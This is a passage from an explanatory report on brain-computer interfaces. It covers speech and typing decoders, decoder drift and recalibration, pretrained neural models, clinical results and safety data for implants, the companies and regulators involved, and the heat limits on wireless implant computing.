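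The phonemes P and B make a good test, because the lips move in the same way for both and the main difference is when the vocal cords start to vibrate. Suppose that the user says "take my" followed by "pills" or "bills", and that the language model gives "pills" a probability of 0.02 and "bills" 0.002. In the simplest scheme, the system multiplies this by the score from the neural decoder:

| What the user means | Candidate | Neural score | Language score | Product |
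|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take my pills | pills | 0.4 | 0.02 | **0.0080** |
| | bills | 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.0012 |
| Take my bills | pills | 0.3 | 0.02 | **0.0060** |
| | bills | 0.7 | 0.002 | 0.0014 |

If the neural decoder favors "bills" and the language model changes it to "pills", the change fixes an error when the user meant "pills" and introduces one when the user meant "bills".

Designers can reduce the language model's influence by raising its score to a power below 1. A power of 0.3 would get both sentences right here, but no single setting works for everything a person might want to talk about. More context also helps. If the user goes on to say "to the bank", "bills" becomes much more likely, which is a good reason to rescore the whole sentence at the end. But the wait is noticeable. With the transformer, T15's system took a median of about 1.8 seconds to finalise a sentence, including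 1.6 seconds for the language models.

A language model also makes mistakes harder to spot, because it selects sentences that sound natural. For example, T15 marked the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only "mostly correct", but a listener could not tell which word was wrong. Without a language model, the error might have come out as nonsense and prompted the listener to ask about it.

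In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, a language model that predicts each Mandarin character from the two before it raised the share of correct characters from 61.5% to 73.1% but slowed communication from 56.7 to 49.7 characters a minute. The test was small and the confidence intervals overlap, so the true gain in accuracy could be quite different. According to *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026), much of the recent improvement in brain-to-text systems has come from better language modelling, not from getting more information out of the neural signal. If so, published error rates probably make these systems look a little better than they are. Decoding names, slang and technical terms depends most on the neural signal, because a language model assigns them low probability.

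Some researchers want to replace the chain of separate models with one network that goes straight from neural activity to a sentence. When the parts are trained separately, a decoder that makes fewer phoneme errors doesn't always produce fewer wrong words. In *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) connected a neural decoder directly to a language model that had been trained on audio. They measured its word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and extra words divided by the number of words intended. On a public benchmark, combining several copies of the system gave a rate of 10.22%, compared with 24.69% for the previous system of this type. The chain is still the better choice for now, because the same decoder with a conventional language model reached 5.10% and took a quarter of the time per sentence.

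### Why decoders stop working

A decoder is fitted to signals recorded during a particular period, and it can become less accurate as those signals change. The filter for the woman moving the cursor uses H = 0.3 and a resting count of one spike. If she keeps trying to move right and her neuron keeps firing four times per bin, the estimated velocity climbs to about 8.1 cm/s and stays there. If the electrode then shifts slightly and detects only two of those four spikes, the same effort produces a cursor velocity that levels off at 2.7 cm/s.

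A change in the resting count can be more annoying. If the electrode starts picking up a second neuron that adds one spike to every bin, the filter decodes the extra spike as intended movement, and the cursor drifts to the right at 2.7 cm/s while she tries to hold it still.

One faulty channel does little harm when a decoder uses hundreds, but far more when it relies on only a few neurons. In *Distinct neural representations during a brain–machine interface and manual reaching task*, monkeys controlled a cursor with only 10 to 20 recorded units, each made up of one or a few neurons. Some units disappeared and new ones appeared from one day to the next, and the researchers refitted the decoder at the start of every day.

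Changes in the user add to the problems with the electrodes. NIH's *Quantifying neural variability and learning during real world brain-computer interface use* (2024), a grant to the University of Pittsburgh, funds a study of how fatigue, pain and stress alter movement signals when people use an implant at home. T15 at first tried to speak aloud, but over time he switched to mouthing words silently because it took less effort. He also stopped imagining hand movements to steer the cursor and just willed it to move. Both changes made life easier for him, but some of the older training data no longer matched what he was doing.

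Practice also changes neural activity. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* followed a person with paralysis who was learning to type through an implant. The person typed faster over several weeks even though the decoder's accuracy stayed the same, and the pattern of activity across the neurons became more compact. This learning helps the user, so a decoder that adapts too readily could interfere with it.

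Even so, the signals can stay similar for more than a year. Card and colleagues compared the pattern of speech activity across T15's electrodes on different days, using a score on which 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. On three of his four arrays, the score stayed above 0.6 even for days more than 18 months apart. Surface electrodes can be even steadier when the task is simple. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review, lists a surface implant that recognised six spoken commands with a median accuracy of about 90% for three months without recalibration. A decoder can tolerate much more drift when it has to distinguish only six commands rather than 39 phonemes.

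### Three ways to recalibrate

The most dependable approach is supervised recalibration. The screen shows a sentence or a target, the user attempts it, and the software refits the decoder using the known answer. This takes the user's time and energy. T15 spent an average of 16.9 minutes a day calibrating his first cursor decoder and 9.2 minutes with the later RNN. That may be acceptable to someone who uses the device all day, but it would take up a large share of the time available to a person who tires after half an hour.

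T15's speech system collects most of its training data during ordinary conversation. He rates each sentence after it appears, and the software uses the ones he marks as correct to update the decoder in the background. After five or six new sentences, it creates a set of adjustments for that day. About two thirds of new sentences go into training and the rest into a test set, and the software keeps an update only if the decoder does better on the test set. It also mixes in data from three earlier days, so that the decoder doesn't fit a handful of new sentences and get worse at everything else. As a result, T15 needed no more than 20 prompted sentences at the start of a day, and sometimes none. One weakness is that the decoder trains mostly on sentences it already decodes well.

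A decoder can also recalibrate without any extra effort from the user, by training on its own output as if it were correct. This works for text because the language model first removes many of the errors. If one phoneme was unclear but the finished sentence is almost certainly "can you turn on the light", the decoder can train on that whole sentence. In a 2023 study, Chaofei Fan and colleagues used this method to keep a handwriting interface working for a year.

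Self-recalibration works only if the decoder is still mostly right. If the system writes "pills" when the user meant "bills" and then trains on that mistake, it learns to read the activity for B as P, making the next error more likely. Discarding uncertain sentences reduces the risk, but a language model can assign a high probability to a wrong sentence. The method is also harder to apply to cursor movements because there is no grammar to check them against, though software can sometimes infer where the user was aiming from the button they eventually click.

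The third approach changes the signals going into the decoder rather than the decoder itself. Researchers train a decoder on one day, then learn a transformation that makes later days' activity resemble that day's. According to *UniBCI* (2026), CycleGAN and NoMAD both work this way. CycleGAN uses adversarial training, in which one network adjusts the new signals while another is trained to tell them apart from the old ones. When the second network can no longer distinguish them, the signals match closely enough for the old decoder to work again.

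Alignment needs no labels, so the user can carry on using the device. But the user must be doing much the same things on both days. If someone writes emails on Monday and browses the web on Friday, the overall activity will differ even if no electrode has moved, and the software may wrongly remove this real difference. Alignment can also match two sets of signals overall but get the details wrong. For example, if the patterns for left and right are mirror images, swapping them gives an equally good match. *UniBCI* reports that alignment methods work well under controlled conditions but still fall short with new people or new tasks.

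For someone who mainly wants to talk, confirmed sentences seem the best source of data, because rating a sentence takes a second and gives the decoder a reliable answer. Self-recalibration suits users who find even rating sentences tiring, as long as someone can step in when accuracy drops.

### Models trained on many people

All of these repairs require an existing decoder. A new user has to build one from scratch, which can take a lot of data. The main public speech benchmarks come from two people, who each contributed more than 10,000 sentences. Researchers are therefore trying to pretrain a large model on neural signals from many sources, as others have done with text and images, and then fine-tune it with a little data from each new user.

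*A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical person who has two recorded neurons, one that fires for movements to the left and one for movements to the right. Data from other people can't show which is which, no matter how much there is. Pretraining may teach a model that such neurons exist and how noisy they tend to be, but the model still has to learn how each new user's neurons map to movement.

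The team trained a model called NDT3 on about 2,000 hours of spiking activity, paired with movements, from more than 30 monkeys and humans. They then fine-tuned it on eight sets of movement data. No version had been pretrained on data from the monkeys in these tests, and only the versions trained on the full 2,000 hours had been pretrained on data from the humans. The pretrained model beat one trained from scratch when there was little data from the new task, but the advantage was gone by about an hour and a half of data. A user could record that much in a few sessions, so this kind of pretraining saves some early effort but doesn't lead to a better decoder in the long run.

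More data didn't help much either. Going from 200 to 2,000 hours improved the results only when the researchers also made the model about eight times larger, to 350 million parameters. Even then, the larger model's improvement over a model of the same size trained on 200 hours was not statistically significant. In another test, the model had 1.5 hours of data from one monkey. Adding 200 hours from other monkeys made no difference, while adding 200 hours from the same monkey helped slightly.

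Ye and colleagues found two failures in NDT3. First, the model reads channels in fixed groups of 32, and shifting the order by 16 channels removed most of the benefit of data from the same monkey's other sessions. Channel order is arbitrary from one person to the next, so this probably explains much of the trouble with new users. Second, when the researchers fine-tuned the model on a monkey pushing in three directions and tested it on five other directions, it mostly predicted one of the three it was trained on. A simple linear decoder did far better. Someone using a decoder like NDT3 after a short calibration could find that the cursor pulls towards the directions they practised.

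Speech results look more encouraging, although not all of them involve new users. Zhang and colleagues pretrained a network on 98 hours of human recordings and 269 hours of monkey recordings by training it to fill in hidden stretches of activity, which requires no labels. On the benchmark from one participant, its word error rate was 6.35%, compared with 7.98% for the best previous single model. The benefit was larger for imagined speech, where the researchers had only 500 and 712 sentences from two participants. Pretraining cut word errors on this task by 39% to 45% compared with the same kind of network trained from scratch. Human data helped more than monkey data, which makes sense because the monkeys were recorded while reaching for things. But the pretraining set included recordings from the same two people, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work for a new user.

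Tang, Spalding and Cogan (2026), in *Pretraining for Sample-Efficient Neural Interfaces*, trained a model called MAPA on 27.9 hours of recordings from seven patients who watched films with electrodes on or in their brains, and kept two other patients for testing. MAPA receives each electrode's brain region and its position relative to its neighbours, which are available for any patient. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on one person's labelled data and tested it on other people. With MAPA, the classifier needed about 164 labelled examples to match the accuracy that took 3,500 without it.

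That 21-fold saving is of limited use because the accuracy was low. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score without pretraining was 0.587, and MAPA's best was 0.608. The tasks were also yes-or-no questions about what the patients were seeing and hearing, which is much simpler than writing sentences. The finding that location matters is more useful. MAPA did better than the ordinary method in both new patients, but without the two pieces of location information it did worse than having no pretraining.

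Other teams have pooled speech data from different people. *Cross-subject decoding of human neural data for speech Brain Computer Interfaces* trained one decoder on the two largest speech datasets and matched or beat decoders trained on each person alone. Boccato, Olak and Ferrante (2026), in *BrainWhisperer*, adapted a large speech-recognition model to neural signals and also got better results by combining datasets. A team at UTHealth Houston trained a decoder on recordings from many people and then adapted it to a new patient with a little more data, according to ScienceBlog's *Shared Brain Data Aims To Bring Speech Back After Aphasia*. The team hopes to help people whose language areas are damaged and who can't produce much training data. Patients who can talk provide convenient data because the sound shows exactly when they said each phoneme, but their brain activity may differ from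 that of someone who has lost speech.

One likely reason shared training might help speech more than movement is that the speech decoders have a separate input layer for each dataset or recording day, which learns how that person's electrodes map onto a common set of signals. The rest of the network can then learn what people have in common. NDT3 had no such layer. Speech is also a harder task with many more possible outputs, so a decoder trained on one person runs short of data sooner.

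*Brain-Conditioned Action Policies for Neural Motor Decoding* (2026) describes two newer movement decoders that address the channel problem. POYO treats every spike as a separate item labelled with its neuron and time, and learns a new description of each neuron for each new recording. SPINT ignores the order of the channels and infers each unit's role from a short stretch of unlabelled activity. Its designers switch channels off at random during training so that it can handle the loss of neurons from a recording.

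A decoder that is accurate on a benchmark may not work live. The network that Zhang and colleagues built uses activity from later in the sentence to interpret earlier sounds, which is possible with a recording but not while someone is still talking. They could restrict the network to past activity, but they expect it would lose some accuracy.

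## How well do brain-computer interfaces work in people today?

Brain-computer interfaces work well enough for a small number of people to use every day. T15, the man with ALS, talks to his family, runs his computer and keeps a full-time job through his implant. Thousands of people with epilepsy have a different kind of implant, which detects the start of a seizure and stimulates the brain to stop it. Robotic limbs, artificial touch and artificial sight are much less mature. Nearly all the results for speech and movement come from studies of one to three people, so they are a better guide to what is possible than to what a typical patient should expect.

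### Turning attempted speech into text

Speech decoding has improved quickly. Each row below describes one person, and the error rates come from tests in which researchers showed the person what to say.

| Participant | Electrodes used | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a stroke, 2021 | 128 on the brain's surface | 50 | 15 | About 25% |
| Woman with ALS, 2023 | 128 in the cortex | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
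| Woman with a stroke, 2023 | 253 on the brain's surface | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| T15, 2024 | 256 in the cortex | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
| T15, 2026, voicing the words | 256 in the cortex | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% |
| T15, 2026, mouthing silently | 256 in the cortex | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

Comparing the two 2023 studies by speed or error rate alone can be misleading. The woman with a stroke communicated faster, but her decoder had less than a hundredth as many words to choose from. When Willett and colleagues restricted the woman with ALS to 50 words, her error rate dropped from 23.8% to 9.1%. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of how researchers measure these devices, puts ordinary conversation at about 160 words a minute and smartphone typing at 36. Both women were faster than someone typing on a phone, but with about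 one word in four decoded wrong, a listener would have to guess often.

T15's system largely solved that problem in its first results, at least for prompted sentences. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes the system, which already had the four 64-electrode arrays he uses now. Card and colleagues then followed him until almost two years after his surgery. In that time he communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and in prompted tests the decoder got more than 99% of his words right.

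Those last two figures come from different conditions. T15 scored above 99% when he voiced the words, at about 31 words a minute. In daily life he mouths words silently, which is faster but less accurate.

His own conversations were harder still for the decoder. His sentences averaged 10.7 words. If errors were independent, a decoder that got 99.2% of words right, its best test result, would produce a perfect sentence

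0.992^10.7 ≈ 92% of the time.

Only 53.3% of his sentences came out completely correct. He fixed another 12.9% on screen and rated 26.1% "mostly correct", which leaves about 8% wrong. Getting 53.3% of sentences right corresponds to getting roughly 94% of words right, so the error rate in conversation was probably several times higher than in the best tests.

Card and colleagues give some reasons for the gap. They had asked T15 to rate strictly, so a sentence with "cats" in place of "cat" counted as wrong. He often ran several sentences together, and a longer stretch gives the decoder more chances to make an error, though one stretch of 215 words had none. Accuracy also varied with his fatigue and the topic. These are good reasons not to read 53.3% as failure, but fatigue and unusual topics are part of ordinary conversation, and a test that leaves them out will overstate how well the device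 works.

The device is still far better than what T15 had before. Trained interpreters could relay his speech at 6.8 words a minute, and he could type at 6.3 with a mouse that followed his head movements. Once he no longer needed a researcher present, he used the implant on 364 of 397 days. A carer takes about 20 minutes to set it up, and it can then run for up to 19 hours. He has logged 3,800 hours of use. Speaking his 1.96 million words at 56 words a minute would take about 580 of those hours, and for much of the rest he was using his computer or had left the system on in case he wanted to speak.

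T15 has written about the experience under his first name, Casey, in *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, with Nick, one of the researchers. Casey calls the speech decoder "only half of the puzzle" because he also needed a mouse to work independently. Wires run through his skin to a cart of computers, so he can't use the system outside his home.

Paradromics, a company in Texas, is trying to remove the wires with its Connexus implant, which has 421 electrodes and sends data through intact skin. In September, Paradromics (2026) announced that its first long-term user, a woman in her 60s with a motor neuron disease, had answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren by phone. She received the implant in June and still has some speech of her own. The company quotes sentences that the system decoded without error. This is an encouraging start for a fully implanted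 device, but a few sentences chosen by the company can't establish an error rate.

### Producing a voice directly

Text leaves out tone and timing. Someone who has to finish a sentence before the computer reads it aloud can't easily interrupt, hesitate or make a joke. Researchers have therefore begun to decode sound from brain activity without first decoding words.

*An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025) describes such a system in a man with ALS who has 256 electrodes in the speech area of his motor cortex. He hears the synthetic voice as he tries to talk, with a delay of about 10 milliseconds, according to *A neural brain implant provides near instantaneous speech*. The system has no fixed vocabulary, so he could say invented words and "um". He could also raise his pitch to ask a question and sing a short melody.

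Listeners who heard a recording of his speech and picked the matching sentence from six options got every one right, but when they had to write down what they heard, they got 43.75% of the words wrong. The first test is much easier, since one distinctive word may be enough to rule out the other five sentences, and the second is closer to a real conversation. Sergey Stavisky, a senior researcher on the project, called the system a proof of concept and said it wasn't ready for open-ended conversation. Silvia Marchesotti, a neuroengineer who commented on it for Naddaf (2025), was more enthusiastic and thought features such as tone would be crucial for daily use.

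A team at the University of California, San Francisco, took a different approach with the woman in the table who had a stroke. Their 2025 system decodes her silent attempts to speak in 80-millisecond steps and starts producing sound before she finishes the sentence, though the listener waits longer than 80 milliseconds for the first sound. According to ScienceAlert, it produced nearly twice as many words per minute as earlier methods.

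The newest voice results come from the University of California, Davis. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reported in November that researchers there had decoded intelligible speech from a 46-year-old man with ALS, and that a 58-year-old trained singer with the disease had sung a musical scale. According to an AI-generated summary on the newspaper's page, word intelligibility was 94% after a reanalysis, and outside experts still want real-time tests. If the system does as well live, listeners will miss about one word in seventeen instead of almost half, which would make direct voice synthesis a serious rival to text.

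### Typing and moving a cursor

People who can't attempt speech comfortably, or who want to write privately, may prefer to type. In 2021 Stanford NPTL, a neural prosthetics laboratory, reached 90 characters a minute by decoding one man's attempts at handwriting. Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues instead used a QWERTY keyboard in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026). Each of the ten fingers has three positions (up, down and curled), which gives 30 possible movements. The user attempts the movement for each letter, and a language model corrects the resulting text.

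Two people with paralysis have used this typing system where they live, and calibrating it took as few as 30 sentences. One of them, T18, a man with a spinal cord injury, reached 110 characters a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%. Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Two People with Paralysis* compares this error rate with that of able-bodied typists. T18 began at only 30 to 40 characters a minute, according to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, so practice accounts for much of his speed.

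T17, who has advanced ALS, reached 47 characters a minute, according to Nature Asia (2026). The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type* says T18 had 384 electrodes across both halves of his brain, while T17 had 128 on one side, and suggests this explains part of the difference in speed. It probably does, but the two men also have different conditions. With only one person in each group, nobody can separate the effect of the electrodes from that of the disease.

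Typing tests count every five characters as a word, so 110 characters a minute is 22 words a minute. Speech studies count the words a person says. Converting between the two is reasonable for a rough comparison, but typing letter by letter allows any name or spelling, while speech decoders are poor at producing words outside their vocabulary.

Cursor studies use bits per second, which are harder to interpret. In the usual test, the user selects highlighted squares in a grid, and researchers calculate

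B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − I) ÷ t

B is the bit rate, N is the number of squares, C and I are the numbers of correct and incorrect selections, and t is the time in seconds. Selecting one square counts for 7.6 bits when there are 196 squares and 5.1 bits when there are 36.

Card and colleagues tested T15 on both grids, once with his brain-controlled cursor and once with an eye tracker. The times in brackets follow from the formula:

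| Grid | Brain-controlled cursor | Eye tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 196 small squares | 2.90 bits per second (one correct selection every 2.6 seconds) | 0.80 (every 9.5 seconds) |
| 36 large squares | 1.67 (every 3.1 seconds) | 2.59 (every 2.0 seconds) |

The implant was more than three times as good as eye tracking in the first test, but the results of the second could justify recommending the eye tracker, which needs no surgery. In practice, T15 uses his eyes to press the large buttons in the BCI's menu and the implant for the small targets on his computer.

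Neuralink reported 8.0 bits per second for its first user in 2024, almost three times T15's score. The company measured this with its own version of the grid test, so the difference in scores may not reflect an equal difference between the devices.

Typing speeds don't convert to a single bit rate either. If each of T18's 110 characters per minute counts as a free choice among 30 options, the grid formula gives about 8.9 bits per second. But English is predictable, and the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that each letter carries only about one bit of information. By that measure, T18 produced about 1.8 bits per second.

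A brain-controlled mouse lets people use ordinary software. In a 2018 study, *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis*, three people with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) used an unmodified tablet to browse the web and send email, and two of them chatted with each other. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (2025), Willsey, Shah and colleagues decoded several finger movements at once, which let a man with paralysis fly a virtual drone.

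Slow devices can be valuable too, because being able to call a carer at night may matter more than speed to someone who can barely move. In early tests, a woman in the Netherlands with late-stage ALS spelled about two letters a minute using an implant that detected little more than a click. She went on using it independently at home for around seven years, according to *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*.

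### Moving a limb

A cursor has two degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), but an arm needs six to put its hand at any position and angle, plus at least one more to open and close the hand. *Eyes-Free Tongue Gesture and Tongue Joystick Control* describes two of the most ambitious attempts. In one, a woman with tetraplegia controlled ten degrees of freedom of a robotic arm through two 96-channel arrays in her motor cortex. In the other, a man with tetraplegia had two 64-electrode recorders placed outside the membrane covering his brain, and after 16 months he could control eight degrees of freedom of an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body.

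The paper also criticizes implants for their cost, their risks and the months of calibration they can require. Its researchers favor a tongue-operated sensor, so they have a stake in the comparison, but their example is strong. A person with complete tetraplegia used the sensor to control a robotic arm with seven degrees of freedom, without brain surgery. An implant has to work better than that to be worthwhile for someone who can still move their tongue.

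Other teams send the decoded signals to the user's own muscles. In a study published in 2017, a man with a high spinal cord injury had two 96-channel arrays in his motor cortex and 36 electrodes in the muscles of his arm. He attempted to reach and grasp, and in 11 of 12 tries he got a cup of coffee to his mouth and drank from it. His movements were slow, partly because electrical stimulation tires muscles quickly. A motorised support helped hold up his arm.

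Walking may be a more promising target, because the spinal cord generates much of the stepping rhythm itself. In 2023 a team in Switzerland connected two 64-electrode implants over the motor cortex of a man with a partial spinal cord injury to a stimulator on his lower spine. He could stand, walk and climb stairs, and the system remained reliable for a year, including at home. After training with it, he could walk with crutches even when it was off. He already had some leg function from earlier stimulation therapy, so people with complete injuries may not do as well.

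### Restoring touch and sight

Robotic hands are clumsy partly because users have to watch them all the time. A 2021 study at the University of Pittsburgh tested whether artificial touch would help. A man with tetraplegia controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex, while sensors in the robot's fingers triggered stimulation of his touch cortex through another 64 electrodes. With the stimulation on, the typical time to pick up and move an object fell from about 21 seconds to 10. The sensations were crude, but he could feel when he had made contact, so he spent less time fumbling. The study had only one participant, as most limb studies do.

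The best results for sight come from stimulating the eye, not the brain. PRIMA, a chip with 378 light-sensitive pixels, sits under the retina and receives images from a camera in a pair of glasses. In a trial published in 2025, surgeons implanted it in 38 people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Researchers tested 32 of them a year later, and 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before surgery. But 19 people had serious adverse events, most of them soon after surgery. PRIMA also requires surviving nerve cells in the retina and a working optic nerve.

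An implant in the visual cortex could bypass the eye. In a 2021 study, a woman who had been blind for 16 years had an array of 96 electrodes in her visual cortex for six months. She saw points of light and could recognise some letters and the edges of objects. Each electrode produces roughly one spot, so 96 can't form a detailed picture. Neuralink plans to use many more electrodes, but its *Clinical Trials* still lists the vision study as upcoming.

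### Treating epilepsy and Parkinson's disease

Closed-loop stimulators have a much stronger clinical record than any of these devices, and their decoding problem is also easier. A device that treats seizures has to recognise a few abnormal rhythms, while a speech decoder must distinguish 39 phonemes.

US regulators approved NeuroPace's device in 2013. It sits in the skull and connects to two leads with four electrodes each, which doctors place where the patient's seizures begin. Most of the abnormal rhythms it detects would never become a seizure the patient would notice, so it may stimulate hundreds of times a day, but only for a few minutes in total.

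The main trial involved 191 people whose drugs had not controlled their seizures. All of them had the implant, but only half received stimulation during a blinded phase of about three months. Seizures fell by 37.9% in the group that received stimulation and by 17.3% in the group that did not. Because both groups improved, almost half of the 37.9% drop may have come from the surgery, the attention patients received or chance, rather than from stimulation.

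Patients continued to improve afterwards. Among those who stayed in a follow-up study for nine years, the typical reduction in seizures was 75%, and about one in five participants went at least a year without a seizure. These figures are less certain because the study no longer had a comparison group, doctors could change patients' drugs, and people who did badly were more likely to leave. Infection is the main surgical risk, and replacing the battery requires another operation.

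Doctors have used deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's disease for decades, usually by delivering the same pulses all day. That can be too much when the patient's medicine is working and too little when it wears off. Adaptive stimulators track a brain rhythm of about 13 to 30 cycles a second, which tends to be stronger when a patient is stiff and slow. They increase the current as the rhythm grows and reduce it as the rhythm fades.

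The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Medtronic's adaptive system in February 2025. In the trial that supported it, 68 people who were already doing well on constant stimulation switched to adaptive stimulation, and most of them kept about as many good hours a day as before. This shows that adaptive stimulation is a workable alternative for such patients, but not that it is better. In a small blinded trial in San Francisco, however, four patients spent about half as much time with their most troublesome symptom on adaptive stimulation as on constant stimulation. The researchers had tuned the system to each person over months, which few hospitals could do for every patient.

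### Companies, research groups and regulators

No company sells a brain implant for speech or computer control in the United States. The FDA lets researchers test one under an investigational device exemption. They usually begin with an early feasibility study of a few people to check safety and improve the design, and then need a larger pivotal trial to get approval. Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, reported in June 2026 that the leading companies were starting to move from feasibility studies to pivotal trials.

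The numbers of people below mostly come from the developers, and some will have risen since.

| Developer | Implant | People | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate, US universities and hospitals | Arrays in the cortex, wired through the skin | 14 by 2021, more since | Feasibility study |
| Neuralink, US | 1,024 electrodes on threads in the cortex | 21 by January 2026 | Feasibility studies of computer and robotic arm control, and of speech |
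| Synchron, US | 16 electrodes in a vein | 10 | Feasibility studies finished, pivotal trial planned |
| Paradromics, US | 421 electrodes in the cortex | First long-term user in June 2026 | Early feasibility study |
| Precision Neuroscience, US | 1,024 electrodes on the brain's surface | Dozens, for hours or days | Cleared for up to 30 days' use |
| CorTec, Germany | 32 electrodes on the brain's surface | First user in 2025 | Early feasibility study |
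| Neuracle, China | 8 electrodes outside the brain's outer membrane | About 30 in its main trial | Approved in China |

BrainGate has produced much of the peer-reviewed evidence, including the results from T15, T17 and T18. BrainGate's *Our Publications* lists Brown, Stanford, Emory and the University of California, Davis, among its partners, and UC Davis Health (2026) says the trial is still enrolling. The trial's purpose is to learn how to build these devices. Several BrainGate researchers advise the companies or license inventions to them.

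Precision's clearance lets surgeons use its thin film to map the brain during an operation or for up to a month afterwards, but patients can't take it home as a permanent communication device. ALS News Today's *ALS Nexus 2026* (2026) reported in August that the company was still developing a fully implantable version. CorTec's chief executive told Alexander that a stroke patient had controlled a computer with the same CorTec implant that was stimulating the patient's brain to help movement recover, and that this was the first known case of one device doing both.

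In March 2026, China became the first country to approve an implanted, movement-restoring BCI for general medical use. The system, developed by Neuracle and Tsinghua University, is for adults who can't grasp because of a spinal cord injury. When the user imagines closing a hand, eight electrodes detect the attempt and an air-powered glove closes the fingers. The device does much less than a Neuralink implant. But its electrodes don't enter the brain, and a simple grasp is enough to hold a cup, so its limited goal probably helped it reach patients first.

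Other Chinese groups are working on more detailed recordings. In March 2025 a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company StairMed placed very flexible electrodes in the cortex of a man who had lost all four limbs in an electrical accident. The team says he was playing chess and racing games on a computer within weeks. The Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing has tested a wireless device with 128 channels on the brain's surface. The Mandarin speech decoder described earlier was reported in a peer-reviewed paper, but the study involved one patient, who had epilepsy and had not lost the ability to speak.

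### From a few users to many

The people in these studies are atypical patients who live near a research hospital, want to spend hundreds of hours on experiments and usually have family members or carers who can help. Surgeons choose each electrode site with unusual care because a few millimetres can matter. One of T15's four arrays responded much less to speech than the others. Each new user also has to supply training data, which Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* calls a major barrier to wider use.

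One person is enough to prove that something is possible. T15 has provided nearly two million words, so his results are not a fluke, and no placebo effect could let a man with paralysed hands type 110 characters a minute. Card and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their results will carry over to other people, conditions or electrodes. Only larger trials can show what share of users benefit, and they should report the people for whom the device never worked along with the best performers.

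Small numbers are a bigger problem for safety, because a rare complication may not appear at all. BrainGate's researchers reviewed the first 14 participants in 2023, after more than 12,000 days of implant use. They recorded 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious, with skin irritation around the connector the most common. Nobody had an infection inside the skull, and nobody died or became permanently more disabled because of the device. But seeing no cases in 14 people is statistically compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true risk as high as

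1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 19%.

Synchron's ten users also had no device-related deaths or lasting disability in the first year, and the corresponding limit for them is 26%. The real risks are probably much lower, since surgeons have long experience with similar operations, but these trials alone can't prove it.

A device can also fail without injuring anyone. Most of the electrode threads in Neuralink's first user pulled out of his brain within weeks, and his control of the cursor got worse. Enough electrodes still worked that he recovered his speed after the company changed its software to make better use of them.

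*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) counts losing a function that someone has come to depend on as a safety outcome, alongside wound problems, neurological complications and blocked blood vessels. Tu finds that trials are hard to compare because some report on overlapping groups of people, measure exposure differently or stop following participants too soon. Tu proposes a small set of data that every trial would collect, from before surgery until the person stops using the device, with extra measurements for each type of implant. Doctors could then start combining results from many small trials well before any company finishes a large one.

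## Why is computing inside a brain implant so limited?

T15's implant is wired through the skin to a cart of computers with mains power and cooling fans. A wireless implant has neither, and almost all the electricity it uses turns into heat inside the head. Designers usually let brain tissue warm by no more than a degree or two, which limits the implant to a few tens of milliwatts (thousandths of a watt), about a hundredth of what a busy smartphone uses.

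Consider an implant that takes 30,000 samples a second from each of 1,024 channels and stores each sample in 10 bits. It produces

1,024 × 30,000 × 10 = 307.2 million bits per second.

The heat limit determines how much of this data the implant can process or transmit.

### How electrical power heats the brain

Current heats the wires and transistors it passes through, and a chip does no mechanical work that would use some of the energy. A radio sends a little energy out of the head, but tissue absorbs some of the signal on the way. An implant that draws 30 milliwatts therefore heats its surroundings at close to 30 milliwatts while it runs.

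Conduction and blood flow carry the heat away. Serrano-Amenos, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation-Informed Power Budget Estimate of a Fully-Implantable Brain–Computer Interface*, model both with the Pennes bioheat equation. In simplified notation, it is

ρC ∂T/∂t = k∇²T − B(T − T₀) + M + P

- ρC ∂T/∂t is the rate at which a small piece of tissue stores heat as its temperature, T, rises.
- k∇²T is the heat that reaches it by conduction from the tissue around it.
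- B(T − T₀) is the heat that blood removes, where T₀ is the temperature of the arriving blood.
- M is the heat the tissue makes itself, and P is the heat from the implant.

Once the implant has run for a while, the temperature settles and the left side becomes zero. The tissue is then just warm enough for blood and conduction to remove heat as fast as it arrives. If blood flow stays constant, doubling the implant's power doubles the temperature rise.

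Kim, Tathireddy and colleagues (2007), in *Thermal impact of an active 3-D microelectrode array implanted in the brain*, calculated this rise for a Utah array with electronics attached and checked their model against measurements in living tissue. The temperature rose by 0.029 °C per milliwatt, so the array could use

1 °C ÷ 0.029 °C per milliwatt ≈ 34 milliwatts

before it warmed the brain by 1 °C.

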